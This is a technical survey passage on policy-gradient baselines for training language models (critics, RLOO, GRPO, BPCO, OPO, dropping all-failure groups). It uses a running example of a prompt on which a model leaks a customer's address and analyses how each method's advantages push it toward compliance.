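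The last row replaces the critic with a simple per-prompt average, much like SPO's tracker. Hou and colleagues call its performance decent, but the model barely improved on its scores before reinforcement learning, which were 80.4% on AIME 2025 and 53.3% on BeyondAIME. A per-prompt average can't learn from similar prompts or estimate the value of individual tokens.

In another experiment, the rewarded writing style changed during training. After each change, the old style earned 0 instead of 1, so many samples suddenly failed. The model recovered more slowly with a baseline equal to the mean of the last 128 rewards than with the critic. That baseline stays high for a while after a change, so every failure gets a large negative advantage, but the first successes in the new style get only a small positive one. Lasting negative advantages for failures were therefore not enough for a fast recovery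 here, though the critic also had the benefit of distinguishing between prompts and tokens.

SAO's results depend on preliminary critic training that outsiders can't reproduce exactly, because the model and data aren't public. In *Li²SAO*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt SAO without that step, using Qwen3-4B. When the main model's training began, the critic's predictions were worse than predicting the average reward every time. On mathematics problems without tools, the rebuilt version's accuracy was 9.9 percentage points below GRPO's at step 100 and 1.7 points below at step 500. On problems with a Python tool, it was 6.0 points below at step 100 but 1.4 points above at step 500.

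Their solution is to begin with GRPO and switch to the critic once its predictions are good enough. While GRPO is in use, the critic trains only on differences within each group, and the software drops groups whose rewards are all equal, so neither the main model nor the critic learns from a group like prompt A's.

Papers whose claims depend less on critics report mixed results. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles for 250 steps and got nearly equal rewards from PPO and GRPO, 0.567 and 0.575. *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a critic with bootstrapping was unnecessary and harmful when the reward came only at the end. *SPPO* (2026) raises the possibility that PPO's instability comes from splitting the answer into tokens rather than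 from predicting its value. If so, a critic with one prediction per prompt might be more stable, but it would no longer show where a refusal turned into a leak.

### Best Practice Critic Optimization

The most systematic attempt at a stable critic is *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (BPCO; Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026). Its first experiment was a sanity test on 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model could already solve. A sound method should reach almost 100% on such a small set, so failure would indicate a fault in the training. Each run had 1,500 iterations of 1,024 completions, and the 2025 AIME was used to test the model on problems outside the training set.

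The team started with PPO and λ = 1 and made six changes:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Limit the absolute change in a token's probability, not the ratio of new to old | PPO's reward had collapsed; training became stable at λ = 1 but not at 0.99 |
| Keep the critic's predictions within the reward range | Training became stable at λ = 0.99, and the reward approached its maximum |
| Train the critic on the actual reward, without bootstrapping | Faster and more stable learning |
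| Stop normalizing advantages over the batch | Similar training reward, less overfitting |
| Show the critic the reference answer | Faster learning, but earlier overfitting |
| Adapt λ to the answer's length, with α = 0.4 | Faster than λ = 1, with less overfitting than λ = 0.99 |

They treat the reference answer as optional and left it out again when they tested the last change. The main model never sees it. For prompt A, the equivalent would be showing the critic the customer's address, which might help it recognize a leak at the first revealing word. But the critic might also learn sooner that the prompt leads to leaks, which would make the overall push fade faster.

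The third change showed that a common check on critics, measuring how much of the variation in its targets a critic predicts, can be misleading. With bootstrapping, the targets contained the critic's own predictions, so this measure rose almost to its maximum even though training remained unstable. A high value therefore doesn't prove that the critic has learned how often the model violates a rule.

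Keeping predictions within the reward range matters most for the sign of the signal. An ordinary critic can output any number, including one below the worst possible reward. BPCO passes the raw output z through an arctangent:

V = R_min + (R_max − R_min) · (1/2 + arctan(z)/π)

With rewards between −10 and 0, V stays above −10, so a violation's advantage can never be positive when λ is 1. V also approaches −10 slowly. A raw output of −6.3 gives −9.5, but reaching −9.99 requires about −318. A bounded critic may therefore keep giving each violation a small negative advantage for a long time, although Qi and colleagues didn't test this. With a smaller λ, the advantage can be positive, as it was for the leak's refusal (+7.5).

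### Why BPCO doesn't normalize advantages

Many PPO implementations subtract the batch mean from the advantages and divide by the batch standard deviation before updating the model. Qi and colleagues object that advantages should shrink as the model approaches its best performance, so that the updates shrink too. Dividing by a small standard deviation enlarges the advantages again, along with any errors in the critic.

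Suppose the critic predicts the rewards for prompts B, C and D exactly but predicts −9.95 instead of −10 for prompt A. Before normalization, prompt A's four violations have advantages of −0.05 and the other 12 completions have 0. Normalization restores the signal to full strength, giving the violations −1.73 and the others +0.58. But if an unbounded critic predicted −10.05 for prompt A, the violations would have normalized advantages of +1.73, and the model would learn to leak the address more often.

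Subtracting the mean can also reverse an advantage's sign, as in plain REINFORCE++. Suppose the critic predicts −9.5 for prompt A, −2.5 for prompt B and 0 for the others, and in one batch all eight completions for prompts A and B are violations. The advantages are −0.5 on prompt A, −7.5 on prompt B and 0 elsewhere, with a mean of −2. After subtraction, prompt A's violations have an advantage of +1.5, which is positive only because the critic's prediction was further off for prompt B.

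Without normalization, these errors and the artificial boost to prompt A disappear. Removing normalization reduced overfitting in the sanity test. On a larger training set the gain was modest, which Qi and colleagues attribute to the model not yet being near its best performance. They still recommend leaving normalization out by default.

### The comparison with Dr. GRPO

Qi and colleagues then compared BPCO, using one completion per prompt, with Dr. GRPO, using 16. Both methods had the same total number of completions in each step. Both also limited the absolute change in token probabilities, so neither had the advantage of a newer update rule.

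| Model | Training task | BPCO against Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | About 40,300 mathematics problems | Better |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | DAPO-Math-17K | Better |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | DAPO-Math-17K | About equal |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Open-ended prompts, rated by a model using a rubric | Faster at first, about equal later |

BPCO also beat an older critic recipe that differed only in its unbounded predictions and normalized advantages. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the older recipe stopped improving on the 2025 AIME after 100 steps. This is good evidence that some of the earlier failures were caused by details of the critic rather than by the idea of using a learned critic.

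The comparison with Dr. GRPO is less clear. With the same number of completions, BPCO trained on 16 times as many prompts per step, and Choi and colleagues found that using more prompts can by itself make gradients less noisy. Qi and colleagues also acknowledge that matching the number of completions doesn't account for the critic's memory and computation. Testing Dr. GRPO with fewer completions per prompt would help separate the effect of the critic from the effect of using more prompts.

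None of these experiments measured what happens on a prompt that the model always fails. The sanity test excluded such prompts by design, because the starting model could solve every problem in it. The rubric task comes closest to training a model to follow rules, but the team reported average rewards, which can rise even if the model keeps violating the rules on a few prompts.

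## What is lost when the advantage is zero, and how much noise does keeping it add?

RLOO, like GRPO, gives prompt A's violations an advantage of 0, although each has a reward of −10. On average, RLOO loses nothing by this, because its baseline doesn't change the expected gradient. Any gradient missing from the all-violation groups therefore has to come from the mixed ones. The baseline does change how long it takes for that gradient to arrive and how noisy it is.

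### The same expected gradient by two routes

Suppose the model complies on prompt A with probability p = 1%, and training uses groups of four with c = 10. The uncentred estimator subtracts no baseline, so a violation has an advantage of −c and a compliant completion has 0. It multiplies each completion's reward by its score and averages over the group. The expected reward is −c(1 − p), and its gradient is c · ∇p. Both the uncentred estimator and RLOO equal this gradient on average. Wan and colleagues derive this for RLOO with agents that act over many turns.

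*Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* works out how much of the gradient comes from all-violation groups when the reference point is fixed. Each completion in such a group is a random draw from the violations alone, so its average score is a sum over violations only:

Σ (π(y | x)/q) · ∇log π(y | x) = ∇q/q = −∇p/q

Multiplying by the advantage −c gives c · ∇p/q, a push towards compliance, although the group contains no compliant answer to imitate. All k completions are violations with probability q^k, so these groups contribute

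q^k · c · ∇p/q = c · q^(k−1) · ∇p

At p = 1% and k = 4, that is 0.99³, or 97%, of the expected gradient. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* also gives compliant answers +c, which doubles the total but leaves this term unchanged.

Under RLOO, the mixed groups have to supply everything. If n of the k completions comply, the average update is

n(k − n)/(k(k − 1)) · c · ∇p/(pq)

For one compliant answer in four, this is 25 times the push that an all-violation group gives under the uncentred estimator.

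| Type of group | Share of groups | Share of the expected gradient, uncentred | Share of the expected gradient, RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four are violations | 96.06% | 97.03% | 0% |
| Mixed | 3.94% | 2.97% | 100% |
| All four comply | under 0.001% | 0% | 0% |

Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, rewrite RLOO's update in a form that makes the zeros easy to see. It is the average, over all pairs of completions in the group, of

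½ · (score of i − score of j) · (reward of i − reward of j)

A pair with equal rewards contributes nothing. A pair with unequal rewards moves probability from the worse completion's direction to the better one's.

The uncentred estimator gets its gradient only from violations. Under RLOO, a violation's average advantage is −c · p, so violations supply a fraction p of the expected gradient. Here that is 1%, and compliant answers supply the other 99%.

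RLOO loses no signal overall by giving zero advantages in groups without contrast, because the mixed groups make up the whole difference. *Gradient Starvation* argues instead that any method with zero advantages in those groups loses most of the available signal, whatever it does in the other groups. The paper reports a large gain from fixed references on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but the method it compares against divides by the group's standard deviation, so RLOO's unbiasedness doesn't apply to that method.

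### What the wait costs

A short run can differ greatly from the average over infinitely many groups. At p = 1%, a mixed group appears about once in 25 groups, or once in 100 completions. Xu and Ding get nearly the same figure for a method that keeps sampling a prompt until both outcomes have appeared. They calculate that this takes 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1 completions on average, which is 100 at p = 1% and about 10 at p = 10%. If a run visits prompt A ten times with groups of four, RLOO has a 67% chance of getting no signal from it. In the remaining third of runs, the signal is large enough to make up for the missing signal in the average.

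This balance depends on the large updates being applied in full. Many training set-ups cap the length of the gradient; Wan and colleagues set the cap at 0.2. If a rare mixed group makes the batch's gradient exceed the cap, the software shrinks the update, and nothing later restores the lost part. Small, frequent uncentred updates are less exposed to this if they mostly point in the same direction. Large batches reduce the problem for RLOO, since a batch with hundreds of prompts like A will usually contain several mixed groups.

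### Why the defence doesn't cover GRPO

GRPO's advantages are also zero in all-violation groups, but its mixed groups don't make up for this in the right proportion, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation as well as subtracting a baseline. The proof that baselines add no bias applies only to the subtraction.

When rewards are only 0 and −c, the damage on a single prompt is limited, because GRPO's expected update is still a positive multiple of ∇p and so points towards compliance. The multiple depends on p and k but not on c. With groups of four it is 1.73 at p = 1% and 1.62 at p = 50%, so prompts at those two values get almost equal weight. In very large groups it approaches 1/√(pq), which is about 10 at p = 1% and 2 at p = 50%. The update then approaches the gradient of 2 · arcsin(√p) rather than of p, so GRPO optimizes a different objective from RLOO. This is in line with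 a result of Davis and Recht that Zhou and colleagues cite.

The direction can change on a single prompt when the reward has more than one part. Suppose half of prompt A's leaks also earn the helpfulness point, so that their reward is −9. At p = 1% the expected reward is −9.405. These are the average advantages for groups of four:

| Completion | RLOO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant answer | +9.41 | +1.70 |
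| Helpful leak | +0.41 | +0.77 |
| Helpful leak as a share of compliant answer | 4% | 45% |

Both methods favour the helpful leak because it is better than the average completion. RLOO favours compliance far more, since a compliant completion's advantage in the rare mixed groups grows with the penalty. GRPO caps the advantage at 1.73 in a group of four, so these mixed groups never outweigh the many all-leak groups, where completions differ only in helpfulness.

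### When the samples come from an older model

The equality between RLOO and the uncentred estimator also assumes that the current model generated the samples. PPO and GRPO often train on samples from a slightly older version, so they correct for the difference by weighting each completion by its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the older one. Without a limit, these weights keep the expected gradient correct, but a completion with a very large weight can dominate the batch, so developers usually limit them.

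*Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) shows that limiting the weights on the scores makes a constant baseline change the average gradient estimate, because the weighted scores no longer average to zero.

The toy model has two possible answers and a single parameter, a logit (the number that the logistic function turns into a probability). In this example, the older model complied 1% of the time, the current one complies 2% of the time, and the software keeps every weight between 0.8 and 1.2. A compliant sample should have a weight of 2 but gets 1.2. The true gradient with respect to the logit is 0.196. The uncentred estimator still averages 0.196, because only violations contribute to it, and their weight of 0.99 is within the limits. RLOO averages 0.118, or 60% of the true value, because it depends on the compliant samples whose weight the software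 cut.

The uncentred estimator does better here only because a compliant answer has a reward of exactly 0. If a reward model added 50 points to every answer, the estimator's expected update would become −0.196 and push the model towards violations, while RLOO's would stay at 0.118. An uncentred method therefore needs a reward scale with a meaningful zero and fairly fresh samples.

Han and Hu recommend estimating the covariance between the reward and the weighted score, which doesn't change when a constant is added to every reward. RLOO already does this when each completion has a single weight. If each token has its own limited weight, subtracting the group's mean is generally not enough. The software must also subtract the average weighted score at each position, which it can compute by summing over the vocabulary.

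### Two possible answers

Two estimators with the same average can differ greatly in noise. Which one is noisier depends on the scores of the violations, and two extreme cases give opposite results.

Take the toy model again, with fresh samples and p = 1%. The score is q, or +0.99, for the compliant answer and −p, or −0.01, for the violation. A violation that is already 99% likely has a tiny score because the model can hardly become more certain of it. Without a baseline, every violation moves the logit by −10 × −0.01 = +0.1, and a compliant answer moves it by 0. The average is 0.099, so nearly every sample gives almost exactly the right update. For k completions the variance is

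c² · p³ · q/k, or about c² · p³/k

RLOO moves the logit by 0 in 96% of groups and by +2.5 in nearly all the others. Its average is also 0.099, but its variance is about c² · p/k. The typical error of one group of four is 0.005 without a baseline and 0.49 with RLOO, so the uncentred estimator's variance is nearly 10,000 times lower. Keeping the absolute signal therefore removes almost all of the noise here.

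### Many ways to violate the rule

Now suppose that there are many different leaks, each fairly unlikely on its own, and that every completion's score has the same length. Let F be the mean squared length of the scores. An uncentred sample has a squared advantage of c² with probability q and 0 otherwise, so the variance of the group's average is about

c² · F/k

RLOO's advantages are zero or small for most violations, and Han and Hu's exact formula gives a variance of about

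c² · p · F/(k − 1)

Both expressions omit terms that are negligible when p is small. This time the uncentred estimator has the larger variance, by a factor of (k − 1)/(k · p), which is 75 at these values.

This is because the violations' scores nearly cancel when averaged. Their average is −∇p/q, and ∇p is p times the average score of a compliant answer, so the length of ∇p is at most p · √F. Each violation adds a gradient term of size c · √F, and at most about 1% of it is the shared movement towards compliance. The rest makes that particular violation less likely.

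To bring the typical error down to the size of the gradient, the uncentred estimator needs at least 9,900 completions in this case, while RLOO needs at least about 130 in groups of four. With only two possible answers, the uncentred estimator needs a single completion and RLOO about 100. RLOO's requirement hardly changes because in both cases it depends mostly on how many completions it takes to sample compliant answers.

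Language models probably fall between these extremes. A model that always leaks in the same few words resembles the first case, and one that writes long, varied answers is closer to the second. Xu and Ding's results fit the second case, since accuracy on mathematics problems with long answers dropped severely when they removed their tracker. They also found that the tracker cut the variance of the advantages by nearly 50%, but we can't tell from that figure alone how noisy the gradient was, because gradient noise also depends on the scores.

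They also estimate how much noisier GRPO is than SPO, and multiply by a separate factor for groups without contrast. For groups of eight at p = 10%, their overall ratio is about 1.97. For RLOO, at least, such a factor would count the same loss twice, because Han and Hu's formula already includes the groups with zero advantages. When all scores have the same length, RLOO with groups of eight has only about 14% more variance than it would with a perfect estimate of the average reward as its baseline.

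### The baseline with the least variance

A single formula explains both cases. The variance depends on b through the average of (R − b)² times the squared length of the score. Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives

b* = E[R · ‖score‖²] / E[‖score‖²]

The best baseline, b*, is the average reward weighted by squared score length. Han and Hu trace it to Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter (2004), *Variance Reduction Techniques for Gradient Estimates in Reinforcement Learning*. The 2001 conference version had already shown that the gradient estimate's variance with any baseline is the lowest possible variance plus a weighted squared distance between that baseline and the best one. For k independent completions of one prompt, the extra variance is F · (b − b*)²/k.

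With two possible answers, b* is −c · p, or −0.1. The violation accounts for 99% of samples, but its score is so short that its reward barely counts in the weighted average. When the scores have equal length, the weights are equal and b* is the ordinary expected reward, −9.9. An uncentred estimator uses b = 0, which is almost ideal in the first case and very poor in the second.

| Baseline | Variance, two possible answers | Variance, many answers with scores of equal length |
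|---|---|---|
| 0 (uncentred) | 0.00002 | 24.75 F |
| −0.1 | 0 | 24.26 F |
| −5 | 0.06 | 6.25 F |
| −9.9 (expected reward) | 0.238 | 0.25 F |
| RLOO | 0.239 | 0.33 F |

The figures are for one group of four samples. The −5 row corresponds to the fixed reference in *Gradient Starvation*, which is halfway between the two rewards. It does reasonably well in the first case, and in the second it is 19 times as noisy as RLOO instead of 75 times.

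Han and Hu also give an exact condition for when a fixed baseline beats RLOO. With two possible answers, any constant between about −9.93 and +9.73 meets it. But with scores of equal length, the constant must lie between about −10.47 and −9.33, so a developer would need to know the model's violation rate quite precisely before choosing it.

Several papers, including Xu and Ding's and *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), nevertheless describe the expected reward as the variance-minimizing baseline without this condition. The two-answer case is a counterexample. Zhou and colleagues are more careful. They prove that, in large groups, subtracting the group's mean is at least as good as any baseline that depends only on the prompt, assuming that squared score length is uncorrelated with reward. They support this assumption with the success of PPO and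 similar methods, which is indirect evidence at best, because a method can work well without an optimal baseline. Han and Hu think the correlation is substantial in language models, since longer answers tend to have longer score vectors and answer length often correlates with reward.

The practical loss may still be small. *Variance Reduction for Score Functions Using Optimal Baselines* (Keane and Gao, 2022) found that the best baseline can be arbitrarily better than the expected-reward baseline in constructed examples, but the two usually perform similarly. But a prompt on which the model nearly always gives the same forbidden answer looks more like the constructed examples than the usual case.

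### A length-weighted approximation

Computing b* exactly requires a separate gradient for every completion. *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline* (Hao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) avoids this with a method called OPO, which assumes that the gradients of different tokens are roughly orthogonal and similar in size, so that the squared norm of a completion's gradient is proportional to its number of tokens. The baseline is then the group's average reward weighted by answer length. If prompt B's violation has 300 tokens and each compliant answer has 100, the baseline is −5 instead of −2.5.

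On prompt A, every reward is −10, so any weighted average is −10 and OPO gives the violations an advantage of 0. OPO also misses the benefit of a near-zero baseline in the two-answer case. If both answers have the same number of tokens, length weighting gives a baseline of about −9.9 in a large group, while the ideal baseline is −0.1. Length weighting doesn't account for the very small scores of tokens the model is almost certain to produce.

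Hao and colleagues compared OPO with GRPO on mathematics problems, using 256 questions per batch, eight answers per question, and only fresh samples. Averaged over the last five checkpoints, single-attempt accuracy was:

| Benchmark | GRPO | OPO |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 95.10% | 95.26% |
| AIME 2024 | 67.96% | 68.50% |
| AIME 2025 | 50.21% | 50.00% |

With 16 attempts on AIME 2025, OPO solved 85.3% of the problems and GRPO 81.3%, a gap of little more than one problem out of 30. OPO also doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so even a clear gain wouldn't have shown that the baseline caused it. The training data excluded problems whose answers in an initial test were all right or all wrong, which makes the comparison less relevant to prompts like A.

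### Where the probability goes

An absolute signal makes the sampled violation less likely, but the model must move the lost probability somewhere. A softmax, the function that turns a list of logits into probabilities, determines where it goes. Suppose each possible completion j has its own logit z_j and probability π_j. If the model samples completion i with advantage −a, and the learning rate is η, the changes are

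for the sampled completion: Δz_i = −η · a · (1 − π_i)

for every other completion: Δz_j = +η · a · π_j

Completions that were already likely get the largest increases. On a prompt where the model nearly always violates the rule, these completions are mostly other violations.

Suppose prompt A has three possible leaks with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 9%, and one compliant answer with 1%. With an advantage of −10 and a learning rate of 0.01, pushing down one leak has the following effect:

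| Sampled leak | First leak | Second leak | Third leak | Compliant answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before the update) | 60.0% | 30.0% | 9.0% | 1.000% |
| First | 58.4% | 31.3% | 9.2% | 1.015% |
| Second | 62.6% | 27.5% | 8.9% | 0.984% |
| Third | 61.4% | 29.8% | 7.9% | 0.964% |

Penalizing the second or third leak makes compliance less likely, because the first leak's probability rises by more than the penalized leak's falls. But the model samples the first leak most often, and penalizing that one makes compliance more likely. Averaged over all samples, the chance of compliance rises from 1% to 1.0007%. This agrees with the expected-gradient result, but the rise is tiny compared with the movement on each step.

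The average improvement also depends on small steps. With a learning rate ten times as high and one sample per update, the chance of compliance falls to 0.955% on average. The gradient describes the effect of very small changes, and with a noisy estimator, more of each step is in directions that don't help. Averaging many completions before each update reduces this problem.

By contrast, an advantage of +10 on a sampled compliant answer raises its probability from 1% to 1.15% at the lower learning rate. RLOO therefore loses little by waiting for a rare compliant sample, because that sample shows which answer to reinforce, while a sampled leak shows only one answer to avoid.

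A real language model computes logits one token at a time with shared parameters, rather than having an independent logit for every answer, so a penalty on one leak may also reduce similar leaks. The penalties can reinforce each other if the leaks share an early token that compliant answers avoid. If each leak is worded differently, the model may just switch between them, which would be consistent with reports that unsafe answers become more varied during training.

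### When the model never complies

*Gradient Starvation* proves its result for p strictly between 0 and 1. If p is exactly 0 and small parameter changes keep it at 0, the expected reward stays at −10, so the true gradient is zero. Every group then consists entirely of violations, and RLOO makes no update.

The uncentred estimator still updates the model, but the updates average to zero, with a variance of about c² · F/k. The model therefore drifts at random among its violations, and a larger penalty only makes it drift faster. It might reach a compliant answer, but it might equally lose useful abilities.

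A softmax never gives an answer a probability of exactly zero, but one in a billion has almost the same effect on training as zero, since ∇p shrinks in proportion to p. Sampling also can't reliably distinguish an impossible answer from a rare one. After 1,000 violations in a row, p could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence, and at that rate RLOO would get a mixed group about once in 84 groups of four.

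Graded rewards can provide a gradient even when every sample is a violation, because RLOO still reinforces less serious leaks over more serious ones. If every violation gets the same reward, the expected gradient is zero and the baseline can change only the noise.

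## What happened in experiments that kept, dropped or repaired all-failure groups?

Most experiments on all-failure groups use mathematics problems, so a failure is a wrong answer rather than a rule violation. The reward is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 or −1 for a wrong one. Some teams gave every answer in an all-wrong group a negative advantage, others discarded such groups, and both report gains. Batch size may explain part of the disagreement, since penalizing all-wrong groups helped in runs with four or eight problems per step and hurt in runs with 1,024.

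### A fixed reference on school mathematics

*Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* makes the strongest case for penalizing all-failure groups. Its preferred method, Sign, sets the advantage to 2r − 1, so a right answer (r = 1) always gets +1 and a wrong one (r = 0) always gets −1. The team trained Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K for 200 steps with four answers per problem, then tested it on all 1,319 test problems using greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token.

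| Method | Advantage in an all-wrong group | Mean accuracy over seven seeds | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | −1 | 73.8% | 64.6% to 90.1% |
| TASA | −0.25 | 45.9% | 41.2% to 50.9% |
| "DrGRPO" | 0 | 28.4% | 26.5% to 30.6% |
| No training | none | 25.5% | none |

TASA also uses a fixed reference, but it splits a total of +1 among a group's right answers and a total of −1 among its wrong ones. Unlike the original Dr. GRPO, the paper's "DrGRPO" divides by the group's standard deviation, so the comparison is effectively with GRPO's advantages.

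In one logged DrGRPO run, 55% of the groups were all wrong and 14% were all right, so 69% had no contrast. The average reward stayed between 0.25 and 0.40. In the Sign run with the same seed, the average reward rose from 0.21 to 0.76, and the share of all-wrong groups fell from 70% to 10%.

With eight answers per problem, DrGRPO recovered to 81.7%, and Sign averaged 85.8%. Every Sign run scored higher than every DrGRPO run, but there were only five Sign runs, and one of them scored 93.6%. The other four averaged 83.9%, about two points above DrGRPO.

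Results on the harder MATH-500 problems don't clearly favour Sign. With four answers per problem and a single run, Sign scored 36.8% to DrGRPO's 31.8%. With eight answers, DrGRPO's three runs all scored between 32.0% and 32.8%, while Sign's scored 43.4%, 21.4% and 23.2%, so a single run of Sign could score well above or well below DrGRPO.

Sign also raised Qwen3-8B's GSM8K accuracy from 57.5% to 75.1% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 70.4% to 81.7%, though the team ran no GRPO comparison on these models. Qwen3.5-2B stayed at 17.4%. The team attributes this to a success rate near zero on most problems, which makes the expected gradient almost zero.

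### How can similar expected gradients give such different results?

A gap of 45 points is surprising, because with only two possible rewards, each method's expected update on a single problem is a positive multiple of ∇p. For a problem that the model solves 25% of the time, *Gradient Starvation* gives the multiple as 2.0 for Sign, 1.43 for DrGRPO and 1.02 for TASA. Sign's expected update is about 40% larger than DrGRPO's, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. But update size can't explain why TASA beat DrGRPO by 17.5 points, because TASA's expected update is smaller.

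The averages hold over many groups, but these runs had few. The log contains 800 groups from 200 steps, or four per step, and only 246 of them had any difference in reward. If the groups were independent, about 23% of the steps had no such group, and the model learned nothing from the reward in those steps. The same would have been true with RLOO. The rare large updates that should make up for those steps may not have occurred before training ended, or the software's cap on the gradient may have shrunk them. The paper concedes that DrGRPO might have closed part of the gap with much more training.

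The wrong answers may also have shared a simple fault. The untrained model solved 81.4% of 200 test problems with random sampling, compared with 25.5% with greedy decoding. With random sampling, DrGRPO reached 85.3% and Sign 93.2%, so the gap between them shrank from 45 points to 8. Random sampling seldom improves a model's arithmetic this much, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

The limit on answer length is one possible cause. The sampling test allowed 512 tokens, while training allowed only 256. Many training answers may have been cut off, or lacked the marker that the checking program looks for. Penalties on different wrong answers would then all discourage the same fault, and all-wrong groups would provide a training signal with little noise. If so, the main result partly measures how quickly each method taught the model to finish its answer properly.

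Sign also gives +1 to every answer in an all-correct group, which reinforces good formatting. Its lead over DrGRPO therefore may not come only from penalizing all-wrong groups.

### The same advantage with the opposite result

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the same advantage. Their plain Reinforce method uses rewards of 1 and −1 with no baseline, which is exactly 2r − 1. They trained two models on Numina-Math, a collection of about 860,000 problems, with 1,024 problems per batch and four answers to each. These are average accuracies on three mathematics benchmarks:

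| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| Reinforce | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |
| Reinforce-Rej | 56.4% | 28.5% |

Reinforce-Rej is Reinforce with one change: it drops every group whose samples are all correct or all wrong. This was enough to match GRPO, so Xiong and colleagues argue that GRPO's main advantage over Reinforce comes from implicitly discarding problems whose samples are all wrong.

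The researchers removed one kind of group at a time on the Llama model. Removing the all-wrong groups raised the training reward substantially, while removing the all-correct groups did little. After that, dividing by the group's standard deviation added almost nothing. The researchers suggest that all-wrong groups produce noisy, misleading gradients that dominate the update.

Subtracting the group's mean is the one variant that doesn't fit this account. It also gives every answer in an all-wrong group an advantage of 0, so it should have helped as much as removing those groups. But it didn't improve the reward, and the model drifted further from its starting point. The difference may come from mixed groups, which the two variants treat differently. With one right answer in four, Reinforce-Rej keeps advantages of +1 and −1, while subtracting the mean gives +1.5 and −0.5. Filtering may also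 enlarge the update if the software averages over only the remaining answers. The evidence is a set of training curves from one 3-billion-parameter model, which isn't enough to tell which difference mattered.

The larger batch probably explains much of the disagreement with *Gradient Starvation*. Even if 90% of the groups had no contrast, a batch of 1,024 would still contain about 100 mixed groups, so every step would have a signal. The all-wrong groups then added little except noise. The answers could also run to 4,096 tokens, so they could contain far more unrelated mistakes, whose penalties point in different directions.

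### Learning only from successes or only from failures

RAFT++ trains only on the best answers, so it doesn't penalize wrong ones. In the runs by Xiong and colleagues, it learned faster than GRPO at first but slowed after about 100 iterations, and GRPO overtook it. By then, the variety of the model's answers had fallen sharply. Wrong answers therefore seem to help a model keep exploring, even though all-wrong groups hurt training in the same study.

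*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) tested the other extreme by giving wrong answers −1 and right answers 0, which is the reward in the shared example with c = 1 and no baseline. According to the summary in *Don't Waste Mistakes* (Feng, Jain and colleagues, 2025), this could beat the usual methods on pass@k for large k. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is right, so more varied answers can raise it even if single attempts don't improve.

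*AGPO* (2026) describes a compromise called Weighted-REINFORCE, which gives right answers +λ and wrong ones −1. With λ = 0 it learns only from failures, and with λ = 1 it matches Sign. A smaller λ should slow the loss of variety, because the model concentrates less on the right answers it has already found.

### Dropping groups and drawing new ones

Dynamic sampling, which DAPO introduced in 2025, removes groups without contrast and draws new ones until the batch is full of mixed groups. If a share s of all groups lacks contrast, the model has to generate 1/(1 − s) groups for each one that the software keeps. He and colleagues measured the cost on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with eight answers per problem and three seeds:

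| Method | MATH accuracy | Share of samples used | Generation cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 65.0% | 100% | 1.0× |
| Drop groups without contrast | 67.1% | 62.4% | 1.0× |
| Dynamic sampling | 68.3% | 54.4% | 1.8× |

The share for GRPO counts every sample, including those with an advantage of 0. Dropping groups without replacing them gave more than half of the gain without extra computation. The gains are small relative to the reported spread of 1.3 to 1.6 points, but they are consistent with the results for Reinforce-Rej.

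Dynamic sampling needs many extra samples when a model nearly always fails. If the model solves each problem 1% of the time, dynamic sampling has to draw about 25 groups of four to find one with both successes and failures. In the example batch, it would keep only prompt B and replace prompts A, C and D, so the model would still learn nothing from its most consistent violation.

*Prompt replay* (2026) reduces computation by storing prompts that recently produced useful groups and reusing them with fresh answers. This greatly reduced the number of groups whose answers all received the same reward and sped up early learning, but final accuracy was no better than the baseline's. Using samples more efficiently may therefore save training time without changing the final result.

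If developers keep all-failure groups in GRPO, the KL penalty can dominate the updates. This happened when *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) trained a model on 190 MATH problems for which 512 sampled answers had been either all right or all wrong.

### Penalizing confident mistakes

Feng and colleagues wanted to learn from all-wrong groups instead of discarding them. With Llama-3.1-8B and 16 answers per problem, nearly 45% of GRPO's groups were all wrong early in training, and about 35% still were at the end. Their method, LENS, penalizes a wrong answer more when the model was more confident in it. Confidence, π̄, is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, which stops long answers from looking unconfident merely because they are long. In a group of k wrong answers, each one's reward is

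−(1/k) · π̄/(D − π̄)

where D is twice the highest confidence in the group. The software then subtracts the group's mean. For four wrong answers, the result might be:

| Confidence | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.250 | −0.066 |
| 0.8 | −0.200 | −0.016 |
| 0.7 | −0.159 | +0.024 |
| 0.6 | −0.125 | +0.059 |

Before the subtraction, every wrong answer has a negative reward, in line with the theory behind LENS. Afterwards, the two less confident answers have positive advantages, so LENS has no absolute signal. On prompt A, it would discourage the model's most likely leaks and encourage unusual ones. That could help the model produce a compliant answer by chance, but it could also just make the leaks more varied.

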